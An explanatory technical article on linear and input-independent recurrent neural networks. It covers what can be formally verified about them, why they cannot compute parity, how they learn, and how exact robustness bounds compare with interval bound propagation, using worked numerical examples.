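# Neural networks with linear or input-independent recurrence: what can be verified and what they can represent

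## Linear layers, linear recurrences and what it means to verify a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Between stages of plain arithmetic, a network normally applies simple nonlinear functions. These account for much of what it can learn, but they also make it hard to prove anything about untested inputs. Some researchers have therefore studied restricted networks. One restriction removes the nonlinear functions altogether. Another applies to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time while keeping a memory of earlier items. It keeps the weights that carry the memory forward the same for every input. Such restrictions make it possible to answer some questions about a network's behaviour exactly, but they also prevent the network from computing some functions.

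### Layers and nonlinearities

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function. Each output unit multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The activation function then acts on the result. A feed-forward network is a chain of such layers.

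A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, such as 2x + 1, and then applies an activation function. Mathematicians call such a sum affine and reserve "linear" for the case with no constant. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses "linear" for both, as many writers on neural networks do, and the difference seldom matters.

The activation function makes a network nonlinear. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), replacing negative numbers with zero. Bollig gives a network of three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers, using the identity max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). No weighted sum of x and y, even with a constant added, equals their maximum for all x and y.

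A classifier produces one raw score per label and picks the label with the highest score. Many classifiers also turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, a nonlinear function that keeps the scores in the same order. A linear network is one with no nonlinear function between its input and its raw scores, so it may still end in a softmax.

### A recurrence worked by hand

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it with each new item of the sequence. In a linear recurrence the update is

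h_t = A h_(t-1) + B u_t

where u_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, and A is the transition matrix, which multiplies the previous state. The matrix B feeds in the new input.

Suppose a state has two units, p and q, which both start at zero. A has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the input enters only q. Each step then sets p to half the old p plus half the old q, and q to half the old q plus the new input. With inputs 8, 4 and 2, the state develops as follows.

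| Step | Input | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5·0 + 0.5·0 = 0 | 0.5·0 + 8 = 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5·0 + 0.5·8 = 4 | 0.5·8 + 4 = 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5·4 + 0.5·8 = 6 | 0.5·8 + 2 = 6 |

Suppose the network's score is 2p − q, and a positive score means the label "yes". After three steps the score is 6. We can also compute this score directly from the inputs. An input of 1 at the first step, followed by zeros, takes the state to (0, 1), then (0.5, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.25), so it contributes 0.75 to the final score. Similarly, an input of 1 contributes 0.5 at the second step and −1 at the third. The whole three-step computation therefore reduces to the single formula 0.75u_1 + 0.5u_2 − u_3, which again gives 6 for the inputs 8, 4 and 2.

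### Four combinations

The transition matrix in this example is the same at every step, so engineers call the recurrence time-invariant. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) describe a wider family, H_i = A(x_i) H_(i-1) + B(x_i), in which the transition matrix may depend on the current input x_i. The new state is still a linear function of the old one. A nonlinear function, usually containing a small feed-forward network, then computes the layer's output at each position from the state. This function acts on each position separately and outside the recurrence, so the state update stays linear.

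That leaves a designer with two independent choices, and each of the four combinations has a model to represent it.

| | No nonlinear layers | Nonlinear layers between recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transition matrix | Plain linear recurrence | S4 |
| Transition matrix depends on the input | Input-switched affine network | Mamba |

S4 and Mamba are state space models (SSMs), which stack linear recurrences, usually with nonlinear layers between them. Their designers give up some computational power for speed on long sequences. Mamba's transition matrix is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state is multiplied by its own factor between 0 and 1, which the current input sets. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the input-switched affine network for predicting text. This network has a separate transition matrix and bias for each input symbol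 and no nonlinearity in its update. The contribution of an early letter passes through whichever matrices the later letters select, so the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs.

The classic recurrent network is not in the table because it applies an activation function to its state at every step, which makes its recurrence nonlinear.

### What a proof about a network covers

Verifying a network means proving a statement about its output for every input in some set. Albarghouthi writes such statements as a precondition, which defines the set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. For example, if the function is x + 1, the precondition is that x is at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1, then the input 0.1 is a counterexample because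 the result is 1.1.

The two-unit recurrence is a slightly larger example. The precondition is that the three inputs lie within 1 of 8, 4 and 2 respectively, and the postcondition is that the label stays "yes". The score is lowest when the first two inputs are lowered by 1 and the third is raised by 1, which gives 6 − 0.75 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.75. This is still positive, so the label stays "yes" for all of the infinitely many sequences that meet the precondition.

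Testing could not establish this, because a tester can run the network on only finitely many inputs. A failure refutes the statement, but passing every test leaves open what happens on the remaining inputs. Explaining a single prediction does not prove the statement either. Foerster and colleagues, for example, trace how their network continues the letters "annual reve" and find that the contribution of the word "annual" changes the predicted next letter from r, for "reverse", to n, for "revenue". Their accounting is exact, but it does not guarantee what the network will do with any other string.

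In a well-known set of proofs about collision avoidance, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from an early prototype of a system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. The paper proved, among other properties, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. In Albarghouthi's version of one such property, the precondition is that the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the network's own aircraft flies fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1500, where the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

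Nobody can write down a precondition and postcondition for "recognises cats correctly", and both Albarghouthi and Bollig concede that verification has to settle for narrower properties. Albarghouthi thinks that choosing the right properties is harder than proving them. This limit seems to us to apply to restricted networks too, because even an exact answer covers only the property that someone has stated. The field is still active. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered tools that year, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

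### Four questions to put to a network

Robustness is the property researchers have studied most. A network is robust if no input in a given set changes the label. In Albarghouthi's example, the set contains every image whose pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, are each within 0.1 of the corresponding pixels in an original image. Bollig instead limits the sum of the changes over all coordinates, so one pixel can change a lot if the others stay the same.

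For networks that process sequences, one can also ask whether any input, of any length, can produce a given output. Alsmann and Lange (2025) call this satisfiability in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*. The same question can be used to check properties of every input. For example, to check that a model rejects every sequence containing a symbol from a suspicious list, an operator can search for a sequence that contains such a symbol and that the model accepts. If none exists, the property holds. Satisfiability differs from robustness because it covers inputs of any length. If the length is known, one can unroll a recurrent network into an ordinary layered one, with one copy of the update per step, but no single unrolled network covers all lengths.

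Two networks are equivalent if they compute the same function. Equivalence matters when an engineer wants to replace a large network with a smaller, faster one. Networks with quite different weights can be equivalent. The running example in Katz and colleagues' work is a network with two ReLU units whose output always equals its input, so a direct connection from input to output could replace it. Full equivalence is a lot to expect of trained image classifiers. Most combinations of pixels are noise, so Albarghouthi suggests requiring agreement only on images close to those in a chosen sample.

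The last of the four questions is whether the state of a recurrent network stays bounded however long the input runs. A single unit with the update h_t = a h_(t-1) + 1, starting from zero, can stay bounded or grow without limit, depending on a. With a = 0.5 the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. With a = 1 it goes 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing, and with a = −1 it alternates between 1 and 0. Growth matters in practice because a computer stores each number in a limited number of bits. As Grazzi and colleagues point out, a state that can count up to t needs log2(t + 1) bits, so a long enough sequence will need more bits than any fixed number.

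### Why ReLU units multiply cases

A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. If its input is positive, the unit is active and outputs it unchanged; if its input is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. Ordinary algebra applies within each case, but a proof about all inputs has to cover both.

In the two-unit network of Katz and colleagues, one unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their difference. Proving that the output equals x is easy but requires cases. If x is positive, only the first unit is active and the output is x − 0. If x is negative, only the second is active and the output is 0 − (−x), which is again x. At zero, both units output zero. Each further unit can double the number of cases, and Katz and colleagues note that a solver that enumerates them may have to solve 2^n separate problems for n ReLU units. Their aircraft networks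 have 300 such units each, which could mean 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, problems.

Cleverer methods often avoid the enumeration, but there is good reason to doubt that any method always can. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. Bollig presents a proof that turns logic puzzles into networks. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0, so it checks one clause of a puzzle, such as "a or b or c". A second group of ReLU units forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the clause checks can add up to the number of clauses, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could be used to solve all such puzzles quickly.

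Real instances are often easier than this. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simple example. If a verifier establishes that a unit's input is at least 3, the unit must be active, so there are no cases to split. The same can happen in the two-unit recurrence. If we add a ReLU to both units, three steps give six ReLU computations and up to 64 cases, and longer sequences give more. But for inputs within 1 of 8, 4 and 2, neither unit goes below zero, so only one case remains.

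A linear network has only one case to check, because its output over a fixed number of steps follows the same formula for every input, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the precondition and postcondition are also systems of linear inequalities, the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

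### Parity and state tracking

A network that is easy to verify is of little use if it cannot compute what is needed, so researchers also need tasks that show what a restricted network can represent. The most common is parity, which means deciding whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the running answers are odd, even, even, odd. Computing parity takes only one bit of memory, which is flipped at every 1, but changing any single bit in the sequence, however far back, reverses the final answer.

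Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which Grazzi and colleagues describe as working out the state of a system from only the sequence of updates to it. Following swaps among three cups to find the one hiding a ball is an example. In the general version, each input rearranges m objects, and the task is to compose these permutations to find the final order. With two objects, this is the same as parity if a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them in place. Harder examples include tracking the positions of chess pieces through a list of moves, or the values of variables through a computer program.

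## What a network with no nonlinearity can represent

A single linear layer can compute anything that a linear network with more layers can. If the first layer turns an input x into W1 x + b1, the second turns that into W2(W1 x + b1) + b2. This multiplies out to (W2 W1)x + (W2 b1 + b2), which has one weight matrix and one bias. Further layers multiply out in the same way. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, conclude that a linear network gains no expressive power from depth and will underfit complex real-world problems.

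Adding layers can even reduce what a linear network can represent. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, and the rank of the product of the network's weight matrices is at most the width of its narrowest layer. If a linear network has 1,000 inputs, 2 hidden units and 1,000 outputs, its weights multiply out to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank at most 2, so every output vector is a weighted sum of the same two vectors, plus a fixed bias. A single layer from 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs doesn't have this restriction.

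### Stacked recurrences

A stack of time-invariant recurrences also collapses into a single recurrence, but one with a larger state. Suppose the first recurrence has state h and outputs y_t = C1 h_t + D1 u_t, where C1 maps the state to the output and D1 maps the current input directly to the output. The second has state g and takes y_t as input, so g_t = A2 g_(t-1) + B2 y_t. Substituting for y_t and then for h_t leaves only the previous states and the current input on the right-hand side. The coefficients are as follows.

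| | Old state h_(t-1) | Old state g_(t-1) | Input u_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state h_t | A1 | 0 | B1 |
| New state g_t | B2 C1 A1 | A2 | B2(C1 B1 + D1) |

The four entries under the old states form the block transition matrix of a single recurrence whose state is h and g concatenated. No entry depends on the time or the input, so the combined recurrence is time-invariant too. Repeating the substitution combines any number of recurrences into one.

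The two-unit recurrence worked by hand earlier is such a stack. Unit q follows q_t = 0.5 q_(t-1) + u_t and outputs q_t − u_t, which is half the previous q. Unit p halves its previous value and adds q's output. In the table, this means A1 = A2 = 0.5, B1 = B2 = C1 = 1 and D1 = −1.

Because of the zero in the top row, the eigenvalues of the block matrix are those of A1 and A2 taken together. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some vector without otherwise changing it. Eigenvalues determine how fast a state decays, grows or oscillates. Stacking the layers therefore produces a recurrence with more units than either layer has, but no new eigenvalues.

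### The impulse response

Suppose a recurrence starts from a zero state and produces the score s_T = C h_T + D u_T after T steps. Substituting the update into itself again and again gives

s_T = C B u_T + C A B u_(T-1) + C A^2 B u_(T-2) + … + C A^(T-1) B u_1 + D u_T

or, more briefly, the sum over k from 0 to T − 1 of C A^k B u_(T-k), plus D u_T. An input that arrived k steps before the end has passed through the transition matrix k times. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive the same sum for a network without the D term.

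Engineers call the sequence CB, CAB, CA^2B and so on the impulse response, because a recurrence with D = 0 produces these scores when its input is a single 1 followed by zeros. In the two-unit example, with the score 2p − q, the term CA^kB equals (2k − 1)/2^k, so the sequence starting from k = 0 is −1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. The first three terms are the contributions of the last, middle and first inputs in the hand calculation.

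The impulse response and D together determine the score for every input sequence, so they also determine whether two recurrences are equivalent. Checking this takes only finitely many comparisons because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the high powers of a matrix are weighted sums of its lower powers. For recurrences with n and m units, it is enough to compare the first n + m + 1 coefficients, after adding each recurrence's D to its first coefficient.

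Recurrences with quite different weights can pass this test. If M is any invertible matrix, replacing A by M^(-1)AM, B by M^(-1)B and C by CM leaves every coefficient unchanged, because each M cancels against an inverse. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, use this fact in continuous time and then add random noise to every unit. Changing the weights this way keeps the average output the same but generally changes the amount of noise in it. Two networks that are equivalent without noise may therefore differ in accuracy on noisy hardware or in a brain.

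### Parity fails at length two

No term in the formula contains two inputs, and no input affects how much another one counts. The same is true if the inputs are symbols and the network looks up a vector for each. A symbol then contributes an amount that depends only on what it is and how far it stands from the end. A non-zero starting state or a bias adds a constant for each length. For a string of two symbols a and b, the score therefore has the form c + f(a) + g(b), and it follows that

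s(00) + s(11) = s(01) + s(10)

since both sides equal 2c + f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1). To compute parity with a threshold θ, the network would have to score 01 and 10 above θ and score 00 and 11 at or below it. The right-hand side would then exceed 2θ while the left-hand side would not. The opposite assignment fails in the same way. The argument makes no assumption about the number of units, the number of layers or the vectors for the symbols, so changing them does not help. Nor does adding a final softmax.

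A threshold on a linear score can compute all 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits except parity and its opposite. For example, counting the ones gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a threshold of 0.5 gets the parity of three of the four strings right. Answering "odd" only for scores between 0.5 and 1.5 would get all four right, but that is a nonlinear function of the score.

The same identity holds for any two positions in a longer string when the other symbols stay fixed, and it applies to words as well as bits. A linear recurrence that scores phrases by sentiment must satisfy s(very good) + s(not bad) = s(very bad) + s(not good), so it cannot score the first two phrases as positive and the last two as negative. In such a network, "not" can add or subtract a fixed amount that depends on its position, but it cannot reverse the effect of the word that follows.

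### The argument about subtraction

Fan, Chi and Rudnicky (2023) argue in *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* that a recurrence with a fixed transition matrix cannot represent subtraction consistently, although subtraction looks easier than parity because a − b is a weighted sum. Their recurrence reads expressions such as 0-1 one symbol at a time, including the minus sign.

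Let v0, v1 and m be the vectors that the symbols 0, 1 and minus add to the state, and let z be the starting state. After 0-1 the state is A^3 z + A^2 v0 + A m + v1, and after 1-0 it is A^3 z + A^2 v1 + A m + v0. The answers are −1 and 1, so the states must differ, which means that A^2 v0 + v1 and A^2 v1 + v0 must differ. The expressions 0-0-1 and 0-1-0 are 0- followed by 0-1 and 1-0, so the difference between their final states is also (A^2 v0 + v1) − (A^2 v1 + v0). This is not zero, so the final states differ even though both expressions equal −1.

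Different answers require different states, but the proof wrongly assumes that the last two states must be equal because they give the same answer. Fan and colleagues allow the output to be any function of the state, linear or not, and such a function can give the same answer for two different states.

One recurrent unit is enough for a counterexample. Let each step multiply the state by 0.1 and then add 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for the symbol 1 and 3 for a minus sign. If the state starts at zero, the four expressions lead to these states.

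| Expression | Value | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | −1 | 2.31 |
| 1-0 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0-0-1 | −1 | 2.3131 |
| 0-1-0 | −1 | 1.3231 |

The digits of the state encode the expression in reverse order, so a suitable output function can recover the expression and evaluate it. This refutes the proposition as stated, but the design is hardly practical. The output function does all the arithmetic, and the state needs another digit for every symbol, while an ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 digits.

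If the output is a weighted sum of the state, however, the conclusion is correct, and a small change repairs the proof. The difference s(0-1) − s(1-0) should be −2, and s(0-0-1) − s(0-1-0) should be 0, but the recurrence makes both equal to C(A^2 v0 + v1 − A^2 v1 − v0). The digit two places before the last symbol should be added in 0-1, where it is the starting number, but subtracted in 0-0-1, where it follows a minus sign. A time-invariant recurrence has a fixed impulse response, so it gives that digit the same weight in both expressions. The problem disappears if all expressions have the same length. For a − b, for example, weights of 1, 0 and −1 on the three symbols give the exact answer.

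Fan and colleagues also support this experimentally, with models trained on strings of about 40 symbols and tested on strings of about 500. All the models were nearly perfect at the training length. On the longer strings, S4 scored 27 per cent on adding digits modulo 5, where guessing would give about 20 per cent, and 27 per cent on mixed arithmetic modulo 5. S4 therefore did not learn a rule that works at other lengths, but the results don't rule out that other weights would work. The repaired proof doesn't rule this out either, because it does not cover the nonlinear layers that S4 normally has.

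### Filters, averages and sums

A time-invariant recurrence computes a linear filter, which is a weighted sum of the present and past inputs in which the weights depend only on how long ago each input arrived. One unit with A = B = 1 keeps a running total. With A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, it keeps an average in which each input loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every step. Three units in a row can store the last three inputs if the first takes the new input and each of the others copies the previous value of the unit before it. C then gives their plain average by reading each unit with weight 1/3.

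A row of n units can produce any n coefficients. So on strings of a fixed length, a linear recurrence with a threshold can compute exactly the functions that a single thresholded weighted sum can.

If the input can go on forever, the finite state restricts the terms of the impulse response to weighted sums of powers λ^k of the eigenvalues, sometimes multiplied by powers of k, as in (2k − 1)/2^k. Weights that fall off as 1/(k + 1) do not have this form, so a finite recurrence can only approximate them. *Approximation and Optimization Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, Han and colleagues) proves approximation theorems in both directions, connecting the efficiency of the approximation to how the target depends on the past.

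Fokam and colleagues trained recurrences without the D term on sequences in which each input resembles the one before. A network with one hidden dimension has only three weights (input, recurrent and output) but must meet a separate requirement for every time step, which it cannot do except in special cases. Eliminating the error requires a direct path from the current input to the output, which D provides. When the network had one spare hidden dimension, training produced such a path without D. A hidden unit whose recurrent weight is zero retains nothing from earlier steps, so it can serve the same function as D.

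### Running without input

A linear recurrence can also generate a sequence without input. Its state after t steps is then A^t h_0, the starting state h_0 multiplied t times by the transition matrix A. *The Power of Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Stolzenburg, Michael and Obst, 2018) gives a three-unit network that produces the square numbers. Its units hold t^2, t and 1, and the update uses the identity (t + 1)^2 = t^2 + 2t + 1. From (0, 0, 1) the state moves to (1, 1, 1), then (4, 2, 1), then (9, 3, 1). The output is a nonlinear function of time even though every step is linear. But the same kind of network cannot square a number it receives as input.

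Stolzenburg and colleagues prove that for any finite list of values, some linear recurrence reproduces the list exactly. They pair each value with random numbers for the hidden units and look for one matrix that turns each combined state into the next. Finding this matrix means solving a system of linear equations, which almost always has a solution if there are enough hidden units. For a list of n + 1 values, n − d hidden units suffice, where d is the rank of the matrix made from the first n values. For example, a list of 100 single numbers whose first 99 are not all zero has d = 1, so 98 hidden units are enough, in addition to the output unit.

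That is nearly one unit per value, so the theorem is more about storage than about finding a pattern. A ring of 100 units, each passing its value to the next, can also replay any list of 100 numbers. A trained network's predictions beyond the end of the list are more interesting, and the eigenvalues determine them.

If the eigenvalues are all different, the state at time t is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by λ^t, where λ is its eigenvalue. Terms with |λ| < 1 shrink towards zero, and terms with |λ| > 1 grow. Stolzenburg and colleagues scale their random hidden weights to a spectral radius of 1, so the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue is 1. When the full transition matrix also has a spectral radius of 1, usually only the terms for one eigenvalue, or one complex pair, remain in the long run. If the remaining eigenvalue is 1, the state settles at a point. If it is −1, the state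 alternates between two opposite points. If a complex pair remains, the state moves round an ellipse and each unit traces a sine wave.

This suggests shrinking a trained network by deleting the components that contribute least. Stolzenburg and colleagues tried this on an arch-shaped parabola and half a sine wave, which look much alike, each sampled in steps of 0.01. The smallest possible networks have three units for the parabola and two for the sine wave. Starting from 30 hidden units, the procedure found the smallest network in about 65 per cent of trials for the parabola and in all trials for the sine wave. The parabola is harder because its matrix has the eigenvalue 1 three times and lacks a full set of eigenvectors.

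### What depth does to learning

Adding layers does not expand what a linear network can represent, but it changes how the network learns. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a two-layer linear network, the error depends on the product W2 W1, so how fast each layer's weights change depends on the other layer's current weights. Saxe and colleagues found exact solutions for this process.

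They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A single matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs then contains everything the network has to learn. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with some strength s. From suitable starting weights the modes do not affect one another, and two numbers describe each mode: a, the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output pattern. They change according to

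τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned. If a and b start equal, then τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), and from a starting value u_0 the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u_0)

This is an S-shaped curve. While both weights are small, each slows the other's growth, so the error hardly changes for a long time. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. Learning a mode takes time proportional to τ/s, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns strong modes first.

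For n weight matrices with equal starting weights, Saxe and colleagues obtain τ du/dt = n u^(2−2/n) (s − u). With n = 1 this becomes τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode that starts near zero gets halfway to its final value in about 0.69τ, whatever its strength. With two matrices and u_0 = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 takes about 1.04τ to get halfway, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 3.45τ. With either one or two matrices, u ends at s. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the stable end point keeps only the strongest modes, as many as there are hidden units.

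Simulations that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, so the special starting weights are less restrictive than they seem. A network with a nonlinear activation function behaved similarly on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the problem.

*Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* (Proca, Dominé and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to linear recurrences. Each mode has an input weight a, a recurrent weight b and an output weight c, so the input at step i contributes to the output at the final step T with weight c b^(T−i) a. Training reduces the sum over all steps of (s_i − c b^(T−i) a)^2, where s_i is the strength of the correlation between the input at step i and the target. If b starts below 1, early inputs have little influence on training, and the network learns faster when the strong correlations come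 late in the sequence.

The best value of b depends on how the task weights past inputs. If every input counts equally, b = 1. If an input's importance falls by a factor λ for each step back in time, b = λ. If early inputs matter more than late ones, b has to exceed 1, which makes training unstable on long sequences, and the solution may fit only one sequence length. *Learning Dynamics of Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Proca, Shanahan and Mediano, 2024) gives an example where the input at step t has strength 0.9^t. The best b is about 1.11 for every length, but the best product ac for a sequence of T steps is 0.9^T, which is about 0.35 for 10 steps and 0.005 for 50. The paper also solves the learning curve of ac exactly for a fixed b, and for one-step sequences the formula reduces to that of Saxe and colleagues.

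All these results assume that successive inputs are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real sequences. Fokam and colleagues drop this assumption and find that b grows from zero to a positive value only if s_(T−1)/s_T is greater than the correlation between the last two inputs. Otherwise the current input already contains as much information about the previous one as the task requires. In their example, the importance of an input falls by a factor of 0.6 per step back. b settles at 0.6 when inputs are uncorrelated, at 0.41 when neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.3, at zero when the correlation is 0.6, and at −0.5 when it is 0.9. In the last case, the network responds to changes in the input instead of accumulating it.

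## Exact output bounds for a linear recurrence whose inputs are perturbed

The score of a time-invariant recurrence is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights given by the impulse response. If each input can vary within known limits, these weights also give the exact range of possible scores. Verification tools often instead bound the state after each step and use those bounds to bound the next state. For linear recurrences this method is valid, but the range it gives can be far too wide. A 2026 proposal for certifying safety classifiers treats the two methods as equivalent.

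### The exact half-width

Suppose that each coordinate of each input can move by at most d, independently of all the others. The final score multiplies the last input by CB + D and an input from k steps earlier by CA^kB. Each of these factors is a row of numbers with one weight per input coordinate. Moving a coordinate by d changes the score by at most d times the absolute value of its weight. To reach this limit, the coordinate has to go up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Nothing prevents all the coordinates from doing this at once, so the largest possible change in the score is

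d × ( ‖CB + D‖_1 + sum over k from 1 to T − 1 of ‖C A^k B‖_1 )

where the 1-norm ‖·‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values in a row. The exact output interval runs from the original score minus this half-width to the original score plus it.

Volkova, Hilaire and Lauter (2015), in *Reliable evaluation of the Worst-Case Peak Gain matrix in multiple precision*, give the same sum for digital filters, where engineers use it to make sure every number fits in the bits available for it. They also construct the worst input by matching signs. In their notation, the current input reaches the output only through D, so their powers of A are shifted by one.

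The two-unit recurrence from the earlier hand calculation had weights of 0.75, 0.5 and −1 and a score of 6 for the inputs 8, 4 and 2. The half-width of its score range is 2.25d, which for d = 1 gives the lowest score of 3.75 found earlier. Dividing the score by 2.25 gives a threshold for d of about 2.67 per input. The sequence is a certified example below this threshold, meaning that its label provably stays the same, while above it some permitted change reverses the label.

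The half-width depends on the weights and the sequence length, but not on the inputs. To certify a thousand sequences of the same length, one therefore computes it once and compares every score with it.

Other limits on the change require only a different norm. If the sizes of the changes to all coordinates may add up to at most d, the worst attack puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest weight. The half-width is then d times that weight, which is d in the example. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the half-width is d times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 1.35d in the example.

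With more than two labels, one must bound the difference between the winning score and each rival score. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that exact bounds on these differences determine whether the prediction is robust. Separate bounds on the scores are not enough, because the ranges of two scores can overlap even when one is always higher, as with u + 1 and u when u varies between −1 and 1. For a linear recurrence, one subtracts the rival's rows of C and D from the winner's and applies the same formula.

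### Box propagation

Box propagation, also known as interval bound propagation, gives each state coordinate its own interval and updates these intervals step by step. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old coordinates and the inputs. If all of these could vary independently, the half-width of the new coordinate would be the sum of their half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Box propagation uses exactly this rule:

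w_t = |A| w_(t-1) + d |B| 1

Here w_t is the list of half-widths after step t, |A| contains the absolute values of the entries of A, and 1 is a column of ones. The starting state is fixed, so w_0 = 0. Substituting repeatedly and then applying C and D gives a half-width for the score of

d × ( ‖D‖_1 + sum over k from 0 to T − 1 of ‖ |C| |A|^k |B| ‖_1 )

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, whereas box propagation takes absolute values first. Mao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear feedforward networks, where the exact half-width uses the absolute value of the product of the weight matrices and the box half-width uses the product of their absolute values.

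An input reaches the score by entering some unit, passing through k transitions from unit to unit, and leaving through C. Each such path contributes the product of the weights along it, and an entry of CA^kB is the sum of these contributions. If an input raises the score along one path and lowers it along another, the two effects partly cancel. Box propagation adds the sizes of the two effects, so it misses this cancellation. The size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes, so the interval from box propagation always contains the exact one.

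The intervals agree if, for each input coordinate and each delay, all paths with a non-zero contribution have the same sign. For the current input, this includes the direct path through D. A network with no negative weights meets this condition, but others can too. Mao and colleagues show that if a two-layer linear network with n inputs, n outputs and no zero weights meets the condition, the signs of only 2n − 1 of the n^2 entries in the product of its weight matrices can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for n = 10. In their experiments with ReLU networks, training on box bounds almost closed the gap between the two intervals but reduced accuracy.

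In the two-unit recurrence, A and B have no negative entries, but C = (2, −1) has one. The sizes of the paths add up to 1, 1.5 and 1.25 for the last, middle and first inputs, so box propagation gives a bound of 3.75d instead of the exact 2.25d. With d = 2, the exact interval runs from 1.5 to 10.5, so the label cannot change. The box interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5, so box propagation cannot rule out a change of label.

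The loss can also arise within a single step. When the same recurrence is built as a stack, unit q outputs q_t − u_t, in which the current input cancels completely. Box propagation still adds d for that input's path through the state and another d for its direct path, for a total of 2d.

### A rotating state

These losses are modest, but in some recurrences they multiply at every step. Suppose the state has two units, p and q, and A rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.9 times its length. The input enters p, and the score is p, so B = (1, 0), C = (1, 0) and D = 0. After k steps, an input has rotated by 45k degrees, and its weight in the score is 0.9^k cos(45k°). The absolute values of these weights are 1, 0.636, 0, 0.515, 0.656 and so on, and their sum approaches about 6.26.

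All four entries of A have magnitude 0.636 (0.9 × 0.707) and one is negative, so every entry of |A| is 0.636. For k ≥ 1, |C||A|^k|B| therefore equals 1.273^k / 2, which grows with k while the true weights shrink.

| Steps | Exact half-width | Box propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00d | 1.00d |
| 2 | 1.64d | 1.64d |
| 3 | 1.64d | 2.45d |
| 8 | 3.56d | 11.3d |
| 16 | 5.10d | 85.6d |
| 32 | 6.04d | about 4,120d |
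| 64 | 6.25d | about 9.3 million d |

The methods first give different bounds at step 3. By then the recurrence has rotated the first input by 90 degrees, so it has no net effect on p. The input reaches p along two paths that cancel, one that stays in p and contributes 0.405, and one that passes through q and contributes −0.405. Box propagation keeps separate intervals for p and q and doesn't track that the same input moved both, so it adds 0.81 where the exact contribution is zero.

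Numerical analysts have long known this as the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives Moore's classical example of a square that rotates without changing size. Drawing an upright box around the square after a turn of θ multiplies its width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1.414 at 45 degrees. Multiplying this by the shrinking factor of 0.9 gives the growth rate of 1.273 above. Smaller turns do not prevent this growth. When a new box is drawn after each turn, one turn of 90 degrees leaves the width unchanged, two turns of 45 degrees double it, and 90 turns of one degree multiply it by about 4.7.

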